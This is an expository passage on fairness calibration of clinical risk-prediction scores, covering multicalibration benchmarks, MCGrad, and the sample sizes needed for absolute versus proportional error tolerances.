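Thoma and colleagues argue against equalising error rates. They prove that if a score is calibrated in every group, a practice with a fixed number of places will find the most future admissions, on average, by using the same cut-off for everyone. Replacing a patient above the cut-off with one below it would lower the expected number of admissions among the chosen patients, whichever groups the two belong to.

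This is a good argument for calibration within groups, but it doesn't support measuring the error proportionally. If a miscalibrated score leads a practice to choose a patient with a risk of 0.12 over one with a risk of 0.14, the practice loses 0.02 expected admissions. It loses the same amount if it mistakenly chooses a patient with a risk of 0.52 over one with a risk of 0.54, so the relevant measure for this purpose is absolute error near the cut-off. A proportional tolerance needs a different justification, such as the concern that staff will stop trusting the score for some groups.

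Scottish practices have also had incentives to review patients with scores between 40% and 60%. The choice between the absolute and proportional criteria matters less for these reviews than for a nurse's call at a score of 13%, because the two criteria's limits are closer together at high risk.

A better model can also improve calibration without any correction by group. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, found that SPARRA's fourth version was better calibrated than the third, particularly for people with a risk near 0.5. Among the 50,000 people with the highest scores, the fourth version identified about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the third did.

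*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) did find differences in calibration by race in a Californian health system. It tested a model of unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits over 12 months on 114,311 people. Compared with White patients, the model underpredicted risk for African American patients by 0.129 and for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods by 0.178. These numbers appear to be differences in log odds. If so, an African American patient with the same score as a White patient whose true risk is 10% would have a risk of about 11.2%. An absolute tolerance of 0.05 would permit this gap of 1.2 percentage points, but a proportional tolerance of 0.05 would not, because a score of 10% would be about 11% too low for the African American patient.

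### Intersections in English readmissions

Hospitals also have to decide whether to list intersections of groups. In *Seeking evidence of intersectional effects in emergency hospital readmissions of adults*, Spencer, Ward and colleagues (2025) analysed 10.8 million admissions in England between 2016 and 2019, of which 17.2% led to an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They tested whether sex, ethnicity and deprivation had a combined effect beyond their separate ones, using a regression that adjusted for age, illness, earlier hospital use and the admitting hospital.

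The Strategy Unit, a health service analysis team, examined ten pairs of characteristics for which theories of intersectionality predict a compounded advantage or disadvantage. Two pairs showed the predicted effect, two showed an effect that contradicted the theory, and six showed none. In a blog post about the study, the team adds that with so much data, any effect in those six is likely to be small. It also warns against extending the result to other outcomes or countries.

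Existing scores can be inaccurate for intersections of groups even when there is no combined effect. LACE, for example, uses neither sex nor deprivation. Suppose that being male and living in a deprived area each raise the odds of readmission by 10% beyond what a score captures. For men in deprived areas, the odds are then 21% higher than the score predicts, even though the two effects don't interact.

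The English result is more informative about how to correct such errors. If the separate effects add up in this way, correcting for single attributes may remove most of the error in the intersections, as it did at Boston Children's Hospital. A hospital could then correct for single attributes and check the results for the intersections. But the English study measured average effects over all levels of risk, so a score could still be wrong for an intersection within a particular risk bin.

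### The risk floor and the number of patients

Average readmission rates of 10% to 17% make the risk floor, ρ, hard to choose, because a floor of 0.1 could exclude many patients. The rate also depends on how researchers count admissions. Stanford's was only about 5%, at least partly because Pfohl kept one randomly chosen admission per patient, so patients who were readmitted repeatedly counted only once.

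A sensible floor ρ depends on the lowest score at which staff act. If follow-up changes at 0.13, ρ could be 0.05. The geometric bins would cover the scores on both sides of the cut-off, and patients below 0.05 would rarely be close enough to it for an error to affect their care. With ten bins, each bin's upper edge would be 1.35 times its lower edge, compared with 1.26 times for a floor of 0.1.

The number of patients is a harder limit. If n patients in a bin have a true readmission rate of p, the standard error of the observed rate, as a share of p, is

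√((1 − p) / (n·p)).

To tell a 10% relative error in a readmission rate p from chance, a hospital needs the standard error to be about 5% of p, so that the error is two standard errors. This takes about (1 − p) / (0.0025·p) patients.

| True readmission rate | Patients needed in the bin |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7,600 |
| 10% | 3,600 |
| 17% | 1,950 |
| 50% | 400 |

These numbers apply to each bin of each group. A group whose patients fall into the five geometric bins between 0.100 and 0.316 would need about 10,000 discharges in total, and more if the patients are spread unevenly across the bins. Adisa's test data included 11,299 admissions of Black patients, which is about enough, but only 1,966 of Asian patients. At a readmission rate of 18%, the standard error for all the Asian patients together is 5% of the rate, and if they were split equally into five bins, it would be about 11% of the rate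 in each bin.

The true requirement is higher when the data count discharges instead of people, as Wang and colleagues' data do, because the formula treats all discharges as equally informative. Ten discharges of one chronically ill patient provide less information than ten of different patients. Statewide data would be large enough for most groups. A single hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would need about ten years of records to collect 10,000 from a group that accounts for 5% of them, and its readmission rates could change considerably in that time.

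## Wider tests of multicalibration post-processing

A hospital needs separate sets of patient records to train a model, correct its scores and test the result. If a group has 10,000 discharges, each use might get only a few thousand. Correction is worthwhile only if it improves the scores more than adding those records to the training data would. Tests on lending, census, image and medical data suggest that it often isn't worthwhile for a model trained on local patients, but can be for a score developed elsewhere.

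### The 2024 benchmark

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary training with several kinds of correction on nine datasets. Five are tables about income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and the use of medical care. The other four contain text or images. The team defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, such as Black women or married people over 60, and left out any group with less than 0.5% of the data.

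They tested the 2018 algorithm, a newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao that in theory needs fewer records, and simple methods such as isotonic regression. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They mainly measured the calibration error in a model's worst group, using a smoothed version of the ECE that doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression gained little from multicalibration on four of the five tabular datasets, where the worst-group error fell by at most about 0.01. On the fifth, the mortgage data, the uncorrected models were less well calibrated, and the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. As with logistic regression in the Boston experiment, ordinary training had probably already removed most of the average error in groups identifiable from the inputs.

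The results for the medical survey, MEPS, show the pattern. The figures are worst-group errors.

| Model | No correction | 2018 algorithm | Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
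| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that correction helps the last three models, which tend to produce poor probabilities. But the 2018 algorithm has the same error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%) whichever model it started from, probably because the search for settings allowed the correction to use up to 100% of the training data. At 100%, there is no trained model to correct, and the algorithm builds its scores from group averages alone. Since 16.9% of people in the survey have the outcome, predicting "no" for everyone would be 83.1% accurate. The team chose settings only by worst-group calibration error, and a hospital that did the same could end up with a calibrated score that hardly distinguishes between patients.

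The benchmark also doesn't show that the uncorrected errors were small. An error of 0.083 is about half the survey's overall outcome rate, though some of it is probably noise. 0.5% of the survey's 11,079 records is 55 people, and chance typically moves the observed rate in a group that small by about five percentage points.

The benchmark also did not measure proportional error. PMCBoost had reduced the Boston random forests' proportional loss far more than their absolute loss, so a test of absolute error could miss much of a proportional correction's effect.

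### Settings and held-out data

Across 30 combinations of tabular dataset and model, the newer algorithms' best results came from at least 15 different configurations, and many configurations did not improve on the uncorrected model. A full search of the configurations on 100,000 records took one to two hours per model.

The amount of held-out data also mattered. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst-group error was lowest when the team held out 40% of the training records for the correction, but accuracy was highest when they held out 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2%. Reusing the training records for the correction avoids this choice, and it occasionally worked slightly better. But on the credit data, it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1. A model can fit its training records so closely that they don't reveal the errors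 it will make on new people.

Correction was more useful for large text and image models. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. In the one on images of lymph-node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. For a language model that flags toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the 2018 algorithm reduced it only to 0.043.

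Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying simple recalibration first and then checking the worst group. The check is essential because fitting one recalibration curve to everyone can widen the gaps between groups, as Platt scaling did in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*.

In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tried to reduce the amount of data that multicalibration post-processing needs. They studied 80 census tasks with up to 81 groups at a time, as many as 55 of them smaller than 0.25% of the population. Their correction used a quarter of the training data, which left very few members of such groups for training. Combining the correction with Mixup, which trains a neural network on weighted averages of pairs of records, worked better and improved the ratio of balanced accuracy to multicalibration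 error by up to 14%. Fair Mixup, a version designed to help minority groups, made results worse in nearly every experiment.

*In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) presents GRADUATE, a method that limits the calibration error in each group while training a model to predict the time until an event, so no separate correction step is needed. A hospital could use it only for a model it can retrain, which usually rules out a purchased risk score.

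### Cardiovascular and fracture scores in Israel

The largest medical test had much better results than the benchmark. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) corrected two widely used scores on Israeli health records. They tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk, on 1,021,041 patients and the fracture score FRAX on 1,116,324. Before correction, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

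The team applied an adapted version of the 2018 algorithm and measured calibration-in-the-large, which compares a group's average prediction with its observed outcome rate. The variance of this measure across groups fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score. The standard deviation, which is closer to the typical gap between groups because it isn't in squared units, fell by about 89% and 76%.

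According to the 2026 review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues tested the correction on the 30% of patients whose data the algorithm had not used, and each group had at least 5,000 members. That minimum is about 0.5% of the patients. The 2024 benchmark used the same share, but 0.5% of the medical survey was 55 people, so the same minimum share can allow very different group sizes in different datasets.

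The study has two main limitations. It didn't test the corrected scores at another institution, and its headline figures describe group averages, so they are evidence of multiaccuracy more than of multicalibration. (The team also examined calibration slopes and plots.)

### Why imported scores may gain more

Suppose a score from another country predicts an average risk of 8% for each of two equally large groups of patients, but their true local rates are 4% and 12%. The score is right on average across all patients but off by four percentage points in each group. A model trained on local records would probably have learned this difference if its inputs identified the groups, so a later correction would change little. The imported score could not have learned it because it wasn't trained on those records. The two scores in the Israeli study also don't use immigration history or socioeconomic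 status.

A hospital also needs less data if it imports a score. It has no model to train, so it can use all its records for correction and testing. It may not even need individual records. In 2020, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used multicalibration to adjust a baseline model to published death rates by age and sex. The team had planned to add rates for people with particular illnesses but dropped the idea because they doubted the quality of those data.

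Many risk scores developed elsewhere, like the CMS readmission model, are wrong for nearly everyone, and a simpler correction than multicalibration may then fix most of the error. The model in *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* predicts hospital visits for falls and fractures among older people. In Bradford, a new population, it had an AUROC of 0.816 but overestimated risk at every level. The average error was −0.874 in log odds, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 4.4%. Shifting every patient's log odds by the same amount would remove most of that error.

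*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, from 2026, recalibrated four diabetes scores in cohorts of African migrants, people in Soweto and people in Sweden. Adjusting each score's intercept and slope removed the systematic error in every cohort. In *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes*, however, recalibration moved the published Framingham model's prediction further from the observed rate. Over 13 years, 7.8% of a cohort of 1,401 people developed diabetes, while the model predicted 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% after.

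*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to correcting such scores without asking why they are wrong. One of its examples is a Framingham heart disease model that overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers recalibrated it without discussing the cause. The cause matters because records, including those of admissions, can understate a group's need and make a score seem too high when it isn't.

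### When patients change over time or place

The Boston experiments used random splits, so they couldn't show whether a correction still works when the patient population changes. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025), Kapash, Barda and colleagues trained models on real medical data, corrected them for multiaccuracy in groups defined by combinations of features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, and tested them on patients from a different distribution. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other the effect of migration.

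Averaged over the two experiments, the mean error in calibration-in-the-large fell by 71.8% in the new populations, and its variance fell by 70.7%. These were newly trained models, so large relative gains aren't confined to imported scores. But these percentages don't show how large the errors were at the start, and a large relative cut in a small error may not matter to a hospital.

A multicalibration correction can still work when the patient mix changes. Suppose half the patients are younger, with a risk of 0.1, and half are older, with a risk of 0.3. A score of 0.2 for everyone is calibrated overall, but if the share of older patients rises to 80%, the average risk becomes 0.26 and the score is too low. A score calibrated in both age groups gives 0.1 to the younger patients and 0.3 to the older ones, so its average also rises to 0.26. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution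 Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves a much more general version of this result, which requires groups rich enough to describe the change in patient mix.

The example assumes that risk within each age group stays the same. If the hospital opens an observation unit and starts sending home older patients it used to admit, the older group's admission rate might fall from 0.3 to 0.2, making the old correction wrong. The 2024 paper extends multicalibration to some changes of this kind, but its experiments were on tasks such as predicting poverty, income and power consumption. A hospital would still need to check its scores after a change in admission policy.

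### MCGrad, Meta's production method

The methods so far need someone to list the groups. With the tree-based *MCGrad*, the user names only the features to protect, such as age and country. Each new round of trees starts from the previous round's corrected scores.

To guard against overfitting, the program first sets aside part of the data. It keeps adding rounds as long as the average log loss on that part falls. If the first round makes the loss worse, the program returns the original scores. Otherwise it repeats the chosen number of rounds on all the data, including the part it set aside.

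This safeguard protects only the average loss, so a round that harms a small group can pass. Suppose a round lowers the loss by 0.001 for 99% of patients and raises it by 0.05 for the other 1%. The average falls by about 0.0005, so the program would keep the round. *Multiaccuracy* gives a guarantee closer to what a hospital would want. If the original model makes few classification errors in a group that the auditing algorithm can identify, the correction can't significantly increase the errors in that group.

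Meta's team tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression each time. The table shows the average reduction in the worst group's error, measured with Guy and colleagues' noise-adjusted metric.

| Method | Many groups generated from all features | Groups listed in the 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees with a list of groups | 11.9% | 51% |
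| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad has a large lead when the groups are not specified. On specified groups, it only slightly outperforms the other tree method and ranks first on only five of the 11 datasets. A hospital that has already chosen its groups therefore has less reason to prefer MCGrad.

MCGrad also lowered log loss by an average of 10.4%, but part of that gain may come from adding trees to a simple linear model. The results from Meta's products are better evidence on this point, because all the models on one platform were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. MCGrad significantly outperformed them in 24 of 27 live comparisons. On a second platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and ECE for 86.0%, with a median fall in ECE of 54%.

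ECE rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later set of 65. The team examined a sample of the failures and found that most came from engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. Hospitals can face that problem without making a mistake, since next year's patients may differ from last year's. *MCGrad* acknowledges that its safeguards may fail when the relationship between features and outcomes changes.

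*MCGrad* disputes Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that correction may reduce predictive performance. Dataset size probably explains part of the disagreement. Six of Meta's 11 datasets have more than 600,000 records, while the benchmark's tabular datasets have at most about 200,000. The two studies agree on the small medical survey, where even MCGrad reduced the worst-group error by only 2.8%.

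Meta's setting is also very different from a hospital. Its systems make more than a million corrected predictions per second, and its engineers can compare two models on live traffic before choosing one. A hospital has far fewer outcomes to learn from, and a poor prediction can leave a patient waiting for a bed.

### How many records multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that, in the worst case, the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² for calibration on the whole population and, ignoring logarithmic factors, 1/ε³ for multicalibration, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many records for calibration alone and about eight times as many for multicalibration.

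Calibration alone takes only about 1/ε² records, because a model can give everyone the average outcome rate and only has to estimate that average to within ε. In the hard case for multicalibration, there are about 1/ε types of people, with risk rising steadily from one type to the next, and the groups overlap so that the model can't lump the types together. It has to estimate each type's risk to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² records per type, or 1/ε³ in all.

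The list of groups in this hard case grows slowly as ε shrinks. If a hospital's list is fixed, the amount of data required again grows as 1/ε², because the groups divide patients into a fixed number of cells and the model can predict each cell's average. With k groups there can be up to 2^k cells, though seven racial categories and two genders give only 14. But a score that took only 14 values, one average per cell, would be useless at triage, so a hospital needs more data than this minimum for a score that is both multicalibrated and informative.

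The known guarantee for the 2018 algorithm is much weaker, at about 1/ε⁷ in the same measure of error, so halving the error could take 128 times as many records. The algorithm usually needs far fewer in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a hospital with a few thousand patients in a group.

These results, like Ye and Li's condition, average a group's error over the whole population. If the hospital wants the same accuracy within every group, the requirement also grows in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data. If the smallest group has 0.5% of patients, this factor is 200.

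### The data cost of a relative tolerance

A proportional tolerance needs more data where risk is low. The readmission calculation required an error to be at least two standard errors. For a relative tolerance α and a true outcome rate p, the same rule gives

n = 4(1 − p)/(α²p)

patients, which grows roughly as 1/p when p is small. For a fixed tolerance d, as under multicalibration, it gives

n = 4p(1 − p)/d²,

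which falls as p approaches zero. The next table compares a fixed tolerance of two percentage points with a relative tolerance of 10%. The two are equal at a rate of 20%.

| True outcome rate | Patients needed, error of 2 points | Patients needed, error of 10% | Outcomes among the patients in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,400 | 600 | 240 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 10% | 900 | 3,600 | 360 |
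| 5% | 475 | 7,600 | 380 |
| 1% | 99 | 39,600 | 396 |

The last column shows that, for low-risk patients, a relative tolerance of 10% requires nearly 400 outcomes in each bin of each group, however rare the outcome is. In the Boston data that Lett and colleagues used, Hispanic women made 10,262 visits, of which about 1,000 ended in admission. That is enough for only two or three low-risk bins, even if the hospital keeps no visits for training or correction. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had about 150 admissions in total, too few to check even the group's average. This helps explain why PMCBoost's errors on new patients stayed so far above the tolerances La Cava and colleagues had set.

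A looser tolerance quickly reduces the amount of data needed, because n depends on 1/α². At a 20% tolerance, each low-risk bin needs about 100 outcomes, and the hospital could check around ten bins for Hispanic women.
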